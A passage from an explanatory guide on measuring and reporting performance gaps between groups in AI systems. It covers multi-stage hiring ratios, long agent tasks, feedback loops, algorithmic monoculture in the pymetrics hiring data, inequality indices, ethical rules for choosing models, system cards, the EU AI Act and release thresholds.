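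The calculation is sound only if the test cases resemble the messages people send. The number of users doesn't change the risk to any one of them, which is 2.5 points higher in Hausa. It matters to a regulator or a company because it affects the total harm. That total also depends on how serious each error is, since one missed emergency may matter more than a million misplaced commas.

A net gap can also stay very small across many decisions even when many individual decisions change. At the rates in Gao and colleagues' résumé experiment, a million decisions by Gemini-2.5-flash would produce a net gap of about 270, but the man and the woman would get different answers about 78,000 times.

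### Several stages

Impact ratios multiply from stage to stage, which is why a process can pass the four-fifths rule at every stage but fail it overall:

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k.$$

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through a five-stage process, and each stage passes 50% of the remaining men and 47.5% of the remaining women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.95 at each stage, and $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, across all five. About 31 men and 24 women get through. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 2.5 at the first stage to 0.7 overall, because so few people of either sex succeed. An evaluator who tracked only percentage points would miss the growing relative gap.

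The formula is exact when each stage's ratio is calculated from the people who reached it. It is only a forecast when an evaluator tests each stage separately on fresh applicants, because the stages may reject the same people. For example, if two stages use the same score and cut-off, everyone who passes the first will pass the second, so the second adds nothing to the gap.

Later stages can also correct earlier ones, even when nobody intends them to. Suppose half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women are strong candidates. A biased first stage passes 80% of the strong candidates of either sex, but 40% of the ordinary men and only 20% of the ordinary women. A fair second stage then hires half of the remaining strong candidates and a tenth of the ordinary ones:

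| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first stage | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Pass the second stage | 220 of 600 | 210 of 500 | 1.15 |
| Overall | 220 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The second stage favours women only because the women who passed the first were a stronger group than the men who did. Most of the initial gap disappears, but some ordinary women still miss a chance that similar men got.

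### Long tasks

An agent that books a trip or fixes a program may need to get dozens of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, then

$$\text{task success} = p^n$$

for a task with $n$ steps. The table compares success rates of 99% and 98% per step, perhaps for the same agent in two languages:

| Steps | 99% per step | 98% per step | Gap |
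|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 points |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 points |

The gap between the success rates is largest at about 70 steps and then shrinks, because the agent fails most very long tasks in both languages. But the relative difference keeps growing as tasks get longer.

Agents can often notice and undo a mistake, which weakens the effect. If the agent catches 80% of its errors in both languages, it completes 90% and 82% of the 50-step tasks, a gap of 9 points instead of 24. But if it catches only half of its errors in the weaker language, it completes 61% of the tasks in that language and the gap grows to 30 points.

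Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks. In the extreme case, where an agent gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, the gap stays at one point however long the tasks are. The table's figures are calculated, not measured on any agent, so a developer who wants to know the gap on long tasks would need to test agents on long tasks. Seah and colleagues' multilingual test of agents scored whole tasks, but it measured safety rather than ability.

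### Feedback

A gap can also affect the next version of a system, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, people are more likely to leave a service that makes more errors for them, and the developer retrains the system on data from those who stay. If a share $s$ of a group's users stay each month and $b$ new ones join, then

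$$\text{users next month} = s \times \text{users this month} + b.$$

If the share of users who stay each month, $s$, and the number who join each month, $b$, don't change, the number of users settles at $b/(1-s)$. Suppose 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Hausa speakers join a chatbot each month, and 95% of English-speaking users and 94% of Hausa-speaking users stay each month. The chatbot will eventually have 20,000 English-speaking users but only about 16,700 Hausa-speaking ones.

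Retraining can then widen the gap. Developers usually train a system to reduce its average error, so a group with fewer users has less influence on the result. If the next version is worse in Hausa and only 92% of Hausa speakers stay, their number will settle at 12,500. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a system starts out equally good for both groups, because a small random imbalance may grow.

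"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proposes training a system to do well for whichever users it serves worst, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group. In a test of text autocompletion with African American and standard American English, this made the African American English users more satisfied. The test measured satisfaction, but the évidence for long-run drift, in which poorly served users leave and the system gets worse for those who remain in their group, came from mathematics and simulation.

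The cycle requires that users have an alternative, that they leave because of the errors, and that the developer relies on their data. A company can break the cycle by paying for more Hausa data. It can also create such a cycle without training on users' data if it puts less profitable markets last, as companies in Madaio and colleagues' study tended to do.

### A simulation of promotions

*Male-Female Differences* (1996), a well-known paper by Martell, Lane and Emrich, shows how a small bias can accumulate. It simulated a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women at the start. Employees received performance scores, some left at random, and the highest scorers from the level below filled the vacancies. Men scored slightly higher on average, with sex explaining 1% of the variation in scores. After many rounds of promotion, women held only about 35% of the jobs at the top.

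One per cent of the variation sounds negligible, but it is larger than it sounds. With equal numbers of men and women, it means that the average man scores 0.2 standard deviations above the average woman:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.99}} \approx 0.2.$$

If scores follow a bell curve, women would make up only 38% of the top 2% in a ranking with this difference. A small average difference therefore has a big effect when a company selects only the top scorers, even if it selects only once.

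In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) extended the simulation to companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women's share fell at higher levels in all three, but it fell less in the smaller companies, which have fewer promotions between the bottom and the top. Even when sex explained 5% of the variation in scores, women's share of senior jobs stayed above the 17% that the researchers were trying to reproduce. The results came much closer when they combined bias in scores with a division between operating and support jobs. Women then made up 5% to 10% of chief executives, compared with 25% to 30% with the division alone.

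A later replication, *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024), makes the original result look less general. It found that the effect takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to appear. The effect also requires a constant difference in average scores, an equal spread in men's and women's scores, and low, random turnover. It was weaker when leaving depended more on performance.

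Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in spread often matters more than a difference in averages. If men and women have the same average score but the standard deviation of men's scores is 20% larger, women make up 28% of the top 2%, fewer than with the difference in averages above. *Simulating Gender Stratification* had earlier found that a wider spread of men's scores produced much the same pattern as bias. An evaluator who compares only a model's average scores for women and men could miss a difference in spread.

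None of these simulations can establish why real companies have few women at the top. Bullinaria (2018), in *Agent-Based Models of Gender Inequalities in Career Progression*, points out that very different assumptions often fit the same real data equally well. Discrimination, career preferences and differences in ability can all produce similar-looking hierarchies.

The simulations apply to AI only if a model scores employees year after year with the same bias. A single model might be more consistent than a changing group of managers, each with their own prejudices. But companies replace their models often, and Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men while most newer models favoured women. A bias that changes direction every few years would not accumulate over decades as a constant bias does in the simulations.

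### When everyone uses the same model

Someone who is wrongly turned down by one bank can usually try another, but this helps much less if both banks use the same model. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

If each of $k$ lenders wrongly rejects a person with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them do is $q^k$. If they share a model that always gives the same answer, it is just $q$. Here is an example with two groups and five lenders:

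| Probability that a good applicant gets no loan | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lender | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Five lenders with independent errors | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.07 points |
| Five lenders with one shared model | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

If lenders' errors are independent, almost every good applicant in either group eventually gets a loan, but if the lenders share a model, applying to more of them doesn't help at all. Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between.

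Models can fail together even if each company trains its own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when several models learn from the same data. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records will contain nobody from it about 37% of the time, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. In that case nothing in the data shows that the group's members are good applicants, and all the models may reject them. With 5,000 records, the probability of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

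Cohen and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by missing records and errors caused by randomness in training. Training several models on the same records can make the random errors less likely to coincide, but it can't supply information about people who are missing from those records. This result is mathematical and doesn't establish how often real companies' models fail because of missing records.

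Benchmarks provide some evidence that different models fail on the same questions, such as the "knowledge-dark" questions about Ghana in *INCLUDE-2.0*. Unless the answer keys or translations contain errors, a user in Ghana who gets a wrong answer from one chatbot may gain little by asking another.

### The pymetrics study

The best evidence about monoculture in real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

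Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications don't get a recommendation, and the researchers treat these as rejections because employers are unlikely to consider them further.

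pymetrics' own researchers had pooled all applications and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. Models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But American guidelines apply to each job separately, so the team repeated the analysis for every position where at least 30 applicants in the group had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

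| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The problem affected about one in ten of the tested positions but about a quarter of black applicants' applications, because some of the affected positions were very popular. If black applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

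The pooled figure hid all this because positions that favoured one group offset positions that favoured another. New York City's bias audits can have the same weakness when they pool data from several employers. Checking a model only during development can also miss adverse impact. Although pymetrics tries to remove it from each model before an employer uses the model, it still appeared among real applicants.

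The main findings concern race, and the team found much less adverse impact by sex. Only 1.75% of positions disadvantaged women and 0.1% disadvantaged men. When they combined race and sex, 8.5% of positions had an adverse impact on black women, but those positions received 44% of black women's applications. Part of this adverse impact may come from comparing more groups, because the highest rate among eight groups tends to be higher than the highest among four.

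About 60% of applicants have no recorded race and 52% have no recorded gender. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they could not test positions where too few applicants had a recorded race or gender. Their percentages could still be too high or too low if people who reported their race differed from those who didn't. The applicants also came from many countries, so these are not figures for the American labour market.

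### Rejected everywhere

The team found that 10% of people who applied for four positions received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6% to 6%. About 84% of applicants applied for just one position.

Some people would be unlucky every time even if the models' decisions were unrelated. To account for this, the team calculated an independence baseline. For a person who applies to positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the baseline probability of no recommendations is

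$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

If every position rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, four applications would all fail about 3% of the time. The baseline uses each position's actual rate instead, and more people were rejected everywhere they applied than it predicts, regardless of the number of applications.

The models can be expected to agree because twelve of the games are the same for every position and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, though few applicants encountered the same model twice.

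For comparison, the team analysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. These companies didn't all rely on one vendor, and the results were close to the baseline:

| Applications | No callback, if decisions are independent | No callback, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
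| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra rejections may be a distinctive feature of relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Ten employers who judged applicants independently and well would tend to reject the same weak candidates, so repeated rejections of real applicants would probably exceed the baseline even without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding about repeated rejection, though not the one about adverse impact. A better comparison would follow the same real people applying through several unrelated vendors.

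To test whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the team drew 1,000 people at random and had pymetrics run their game results through 495 models. This worked for 939 of them, and each was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the team also ran a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to models that shared at least one other applicant with their actual choices. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter.

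### Does monoculture shut more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing can affect who those ten are. A candidate who comes second at one company rises to the top of the list at the next, because the winner is no longer available.

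Hedden and Raghavan argue that people can lose out under many algorithms without coming last in any of them. They are responding to the seemingly natural objection that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole group, while 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. With three candidates, two employers and random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless, whether the employers share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

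Whether sharing one algorithm makes a group more likely to be shut out depends on what we know about the available algorithms. If every one of them puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be shut out. If none does, sharing one prevents this, whereas a mixture could still shut out a group by chance. Another advantage of sharing is that investigators have only one system to examine and correct.

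This is a strong argument about jobs, where vacancies are limited. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that approves one more good borrower needn't turn another away. If every bank uses the same cut-off on the same score, fewer people may get loans in total. The argument is also only about who gets a job, while the pymetrics study measured who gets past the first screening. Hedden and Raghavan think getting past the screening has little value to someone who then isn't hired. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that a person whom every algorithm screens out has had no real chance.

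Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information. Several independent judges can notice different strengths in candidates, and their errors partly cancel out. Employers may still all choose the shared algorithm if it is more accurate than their own, even though they would hire better people overall if each employer used its own algorithm. An algorithm that averaged many different ones could avoid this loss, but it isn't clear that companies could build one.

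In theory, the loss has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when employers each choose their own source of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would produce. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A screener that consistently ranks strong women below weaker men breaks this assumption, and the guarantee weakens as such errors become more serious. The guarantee also covers only the total value to employers, so it does not protect any particular group.

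The pymetrics data can't settle the dispute over exclusion. They show that one vendor's models repeatedly rejected some people, but not whom the employers eventually hired or whether those rejected found work elsewhere. So far, researchers have only modelled whether shared screening keeps anyone unemployed for longer.

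## Weighing the groups, choosing a model and reporting the results

Scores for each group often don't settle which model to use, because one model may be better for some groups and worse for others. Suppose a company is choosing between two models for customers who write in English, Hindi and Hausa, with these invented scores:

| | English | Hindi | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 80 | 50 |
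| Model B | 82 | 74 | 63 |

The company has to weigh the three languages against each other somehow, and its choice of model depends on how it does so.

### Seven ways to summarise the scores

In the table below, $s_g$ is the score of group $g$, $K$ is the number of groups, $M$ is the macro-average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group scores. The weights $w_g$ are shares of users, here 60% for English, 30% for Hindi and 10% for Hausa.

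| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | $M=\frac{1}{K}\sum_g s_g$ | 74 | 73 | A |
| User-weighted average | $\sum_g w_g s_g$ | 84.2 | 77.7 | A |
| Worst-group score | $\min_g s_g$ | 50 | 63 | B |
| Best-to-worst gap | $\max_g s_g-\min_g s_g$ | 42 | 19 | B |
| Coefficient of variation | $\sigma/M$ | 0.24 | 0.11 | B |
| Gini coefficient | $G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lvert s_i-s_j\rvert}{2K^2M}$ | 0.13 | 0.06 | B |
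| Sen welfare | $M(1-G)$ | 64.7 | 68.8 | B |

The weighted average depends heavily on the weights. If half the users wrote in Hausa, 30% in English and 20% in Hindi, B would lead 70.9 to 68.6. Weighting by the people a company means to serve is usually better than weighting by its current users, because a product that serves Hausa speakers badly may have few of them as users.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, comes from the differences between every pair of groups. For model A these are 12, 30 and 42, and the formula counts each pair twice:

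$$G=\frac{2\,(12+30+42)}{2\times 9\times 74}\approx 0.126.$$

Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, reduces the average in proportion to this inequality. It equals the average result of drawing two languages at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeping the lower score. With three languages, the lowest score gets a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the highest 1/9.

The worst-group score and the best-to-worst gap are sensitive to noise. If a model's true score is 80% in each of 50 languages, and each language has 200 separate questions, the lowest measured score will be about 74% on average and the highest about 86%. An evaluator who reports only these two figures will show a gap of about 12 points when the true gap is zero. The gap also tends to grow as an evaluator adds languages, so it isn't comparable between tests that cover different numbers of languages.

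With just two groups, such as women and men, an index of inequality tells readers nothing that they can't see from the two scores.

### How a weak model can look fair

If a model scores 40 in every language, its gap, coefficient of variation and Gini coefficient are all zero. It is therefore fairer than model B by all three indices, although it is worse for everyone.

In *DEPART*, Sarvam-30B averaged 35.4% on tests of understanding and Aya Expanse 32B averaged 56.2%. Sarvam-30B nevertheless had the lower Gini coefficient (0.110 against 0.112) and the lower coefficient of variation (0.153 against 0.180). A buyer who relied on either index would pick the model that scores 21 points lower. Sen welfare sensibly ranks Aya Expanse 32B higher (0.502 against 0.325). Guessing may partly explain why the weaker model's scores look more equal. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on four-option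 questions in any language, so a weak model's scores have little room to vary.

A low index can also hide a large gap. The larger Qwen3.5 model had the lowest Gini coefficient on these tests, 0.064, but the gap between its best and worst languages averaged 36% of its mean score.

Results can even reverse if an evaluator measures errors instead of correct answers. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 96% in English and from 70% to 90% in Hausa, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 6. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.067 to 0.032 for accuracy, suggesting that performance has become more equal, but rises from 0.20 to 0.43 for error rates, suggesting the opposite.

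### The ethical case for each rule

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) uses ideas from economics and moral philosophy to compare ways of choosing between models. The least controversial is the Pareto principle, which is to choose a model that does at least as well as its rivals in every language. Often no model meets this standard, as with A and B. In one published comparison of three models, Unicoder had the highest average on seven of nine tasks but met the Pareto standard on only three.

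Researchers then usually fall back on the average, a utilitarian choice that aims for the greatest total benefit. Weighting by users counts each person's correct answer equally, while the macro-average counts each language equally, however many people speak it. A company can't use mathematics to decide between them, because under fairly general assumptions, every model that no rival beats in every group has the highest average for some set of weights.

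The max-min rule, which Choudhury and Deshpande associate with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the model with the highest score for its worst-scoring group. One argument for the rule applies when a company has no idea who will use its product. In the worst case, every user writes in the model's weakest language, and the max-min rule picks the model that does best in that case.

The other argument starts from the Pareto principle, some consistency conditions and the assumption that narrowing a gap between two languages is an improvement if the other scores stay the same. Together these imply the max-min rule. But the assumption about gaps is stronger than it sounds, because it applies even if the weaker language gains one point and the stronger one loses 30. The max-min rule would therefore rank a model that scores 64 in all three languages above model B, for a gain of one point in Hausa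 and a loss of 18 in English and 10 in Hindi, which few companies could justify to their users.

The rule is more persuasive when the averages are close. In a test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE averaged 72.3, but in their worst languages XLM-R scored 15.9 and MMTE scored 43.1. Anyone who cares even slightly about the worst-served language would prefer MMTE. A score as low as 15.9 can also come from a faulty test, so Choudhury and Deshpande advise investigating outliers before applying any rule. If two models tie on their worst language, the lex-min rule compares their second-worst, and so on.

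Egalitarians want equal accuracy in every language. Choudhury and Deshpande regard this as a good long-term goal, but strictly requiring it now could mean levelling down by choosing a model that is worse overall.

Another view accepts gaps that reflect how much work people have put into a language, for example by labelling data, but not gaps due to luck. On this view, it would be unfair for a model to do better in Dutch than in Japanese merely because Dutch resembles English. But the people who use a language seldom decide how much anyone invests in it, so a Hausa speaker hardly deserves worse answers because companies paid for less Hausa data.

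Choudhury and Deshpande favour the max-min rule in research on multilingual models, and ask researchers to state whichever rule they follow. For a product, a reasonable compromise is to set a minimum score for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, and choose the model with the highest user-weighted average among those that meet it. The company would choose B with a minimum of 60 and A with a minimum of 50. The ethical judgement then lies in the choice of minimum, which others can see and object to.

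If the company can afford to run both models, it can use A for English and Hindi and B for Hausa, which gives scores of 92, 80 and 63.

### What a report should contain

Barocas and colleagues argue that evaluators should document their choices and trade-offs so that others can interpret the results. For the health-advice assistant in Nigeria and Niger, the documentation might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
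|---|---|
| Group definitions and source of labels | Language and country set by the prompt; gender stated, suggested by a name or absent |
| Items | 794 translated descriptions of symptoms, 394 of them urgent, after removing 6 with translation errors |
| Tests and corrections | One comparison chosen in advance, Hausa with English in Nigeria; all others exploratory |
| Missing groups | No tests in Yoruba, Igbo or Zarma |
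| System and settings | Exact model version, date, system prompt, filters, number of answers per item |
| Grader | Doctors who speak the language, with their rate of disagreement |
| Summary rule | At most 10% of urgent cases missed in every group |

The results then need to include each group's miss rate and its gap, both with an interval. Here the gap is the group's miss rate minus the rate for English in Nigeria, calculated on the same cases. All figures are invented.

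| Group | Urgent cases missed | Gap in points | Other cases wrongly treated as urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Nigeria | 16 of 394: 4.1% (2.5 to 6.5) | – | 40 of 400: 10.0% (7.4 to 13.3) |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 26 of 394: 6.6% (4.5 to 9.5) | 2.5 (−0.2 to 5.3) | 44 of 400: 11.0% (8.3 to 14.4) |
| Hausa, Niger | 30 of 394: 7.6% (5.4 to 10.7) | 3.6 (0.5 to 6.6) | 42 of 400: 10.5% (7.9 to 13.9) |
| French, Niger | 20 of 394: 5.1% (3.3 to 7.7) | 1.0 (−1.3 to 3.3) | 36 of 400: 9.0% (6.6 to 12.2) |

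A second table should give the same columns by gender. If privacy allows, the company should also release the result for each item so that readers can run paired tests.

### What developers publish

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a released model. The card would describe the model's intended uses and report its performance for different groups, including combinations such as women with darker skin. Barocas and colleagues noted two years later that developers seldom published such breakdowns, and hoped that model cards would change that.

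Leading developers now publish far longer documents, often called system cards, but these can still include few results by group. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 that output quality varies by language. The multilingual section, however, gives one average for each benchmark: 94.0% across 42 languages on Global-MMLU and 93.0% across 11 on MILU, which tests knowledge of India. The model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, averaged 93.6% on Global-MMLU. The 0.4-point improvement could come from a 17-point gain in a single language, or from small gains in most languages that outweighed losses in a few.

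The card's social bias results come from BBQ and combine gender with the benchmark's other attributes. The overall bias scores are 0.03% on ambiguous questions and −0.91% on unambiguous ones. A score is positive if errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away, so a bias on gender could cancel an opposite bias on age.

Anthropic reports its settings more thoroughly. It says which version of the model it tested, whether safeguards were on, and how many times it ran each multilingual benchmark. It also gives error margins for its main safety rates. These details matter because a score may combine answers from more than one model. In a test of health advice, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answered whenever a safety filter blocked Fable 5.1.

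OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down safety results by type of harm and reports separate tests for users under 18, so a system card can include results for a particular group of users. According to its dated change log, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores nineteen days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Anyone citing a system card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

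Publishing only averages also limits what others can learn. Hu and colleagues wanted to test whether particular tasks are unusually hard in particular languages, but they had to use a simpler statistical model because many benchmarks published only averages across languages. They ask researchers to publish a score for every language.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, to document some results by group. A provider is the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name. Its technical documentation must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The documentation must also describe the tests and metrics used, including those for potentially discriminatory effects.

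Authorities can ask to see the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Customers get instructions for use, which must cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't say which groups to compare, so a provider could meet the duty by reporting results by sex but not by language. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

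The text adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two start dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

### Release thresholds and repeat tests

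A company that sets a threshold for release should also say how it will treat uncertainty. The health assistant's measured miss rate is below the 10% limit in all four groups. But for Hausa in Niger the interval extends to 10.7%, so the company can't be confident that the true rate is within the limit. If it requires the whole interval to be below 10%, it has to improve the assistant or test more cases. If the measured miss rate stayed the same, about 600 urgent cases would be enough.

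A rule that every group must pass needs no Bonferroni correction, because a single failing group stops the release. The greater danger is that the rule will block a good system. If each of 50 languages meets the standard and has a 95% chance of passing, all 50 will pass only about 8% of the time, assuming the results are independent. The company could use larger tests or launch only in the languages that pass. It should decide in advance how many retests to allow and use new cases for each, because a failing language will eventually pass by luck if the team keeps retesting it.

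Any change to the model, its instructions or its filters requires another test, because a system prompt alone can change safety results considerably, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1. Comparing a new score with an old published one is risky, since Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their tests change between system cards. Running the old and new versions on the same items with the same grader is safer.

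Suppose an update to a chatbot corrects 30 of its wrong answers in English and spoils 10 right ones, out of 400 questions. On the same 400 questions in Hausa, it corrects 12 and spoils 28. English gains five points, Hausa loses four, and the macro-average of the two rises by half a point. McNemar's test on the Hausa answers gives

$$z=\frac{12-28}{\sqrt{12+28}}\approx -2.5,$$

so the loss is statistically significant. The company could keep the old version for Hausa speakers until it has fixed the problem.
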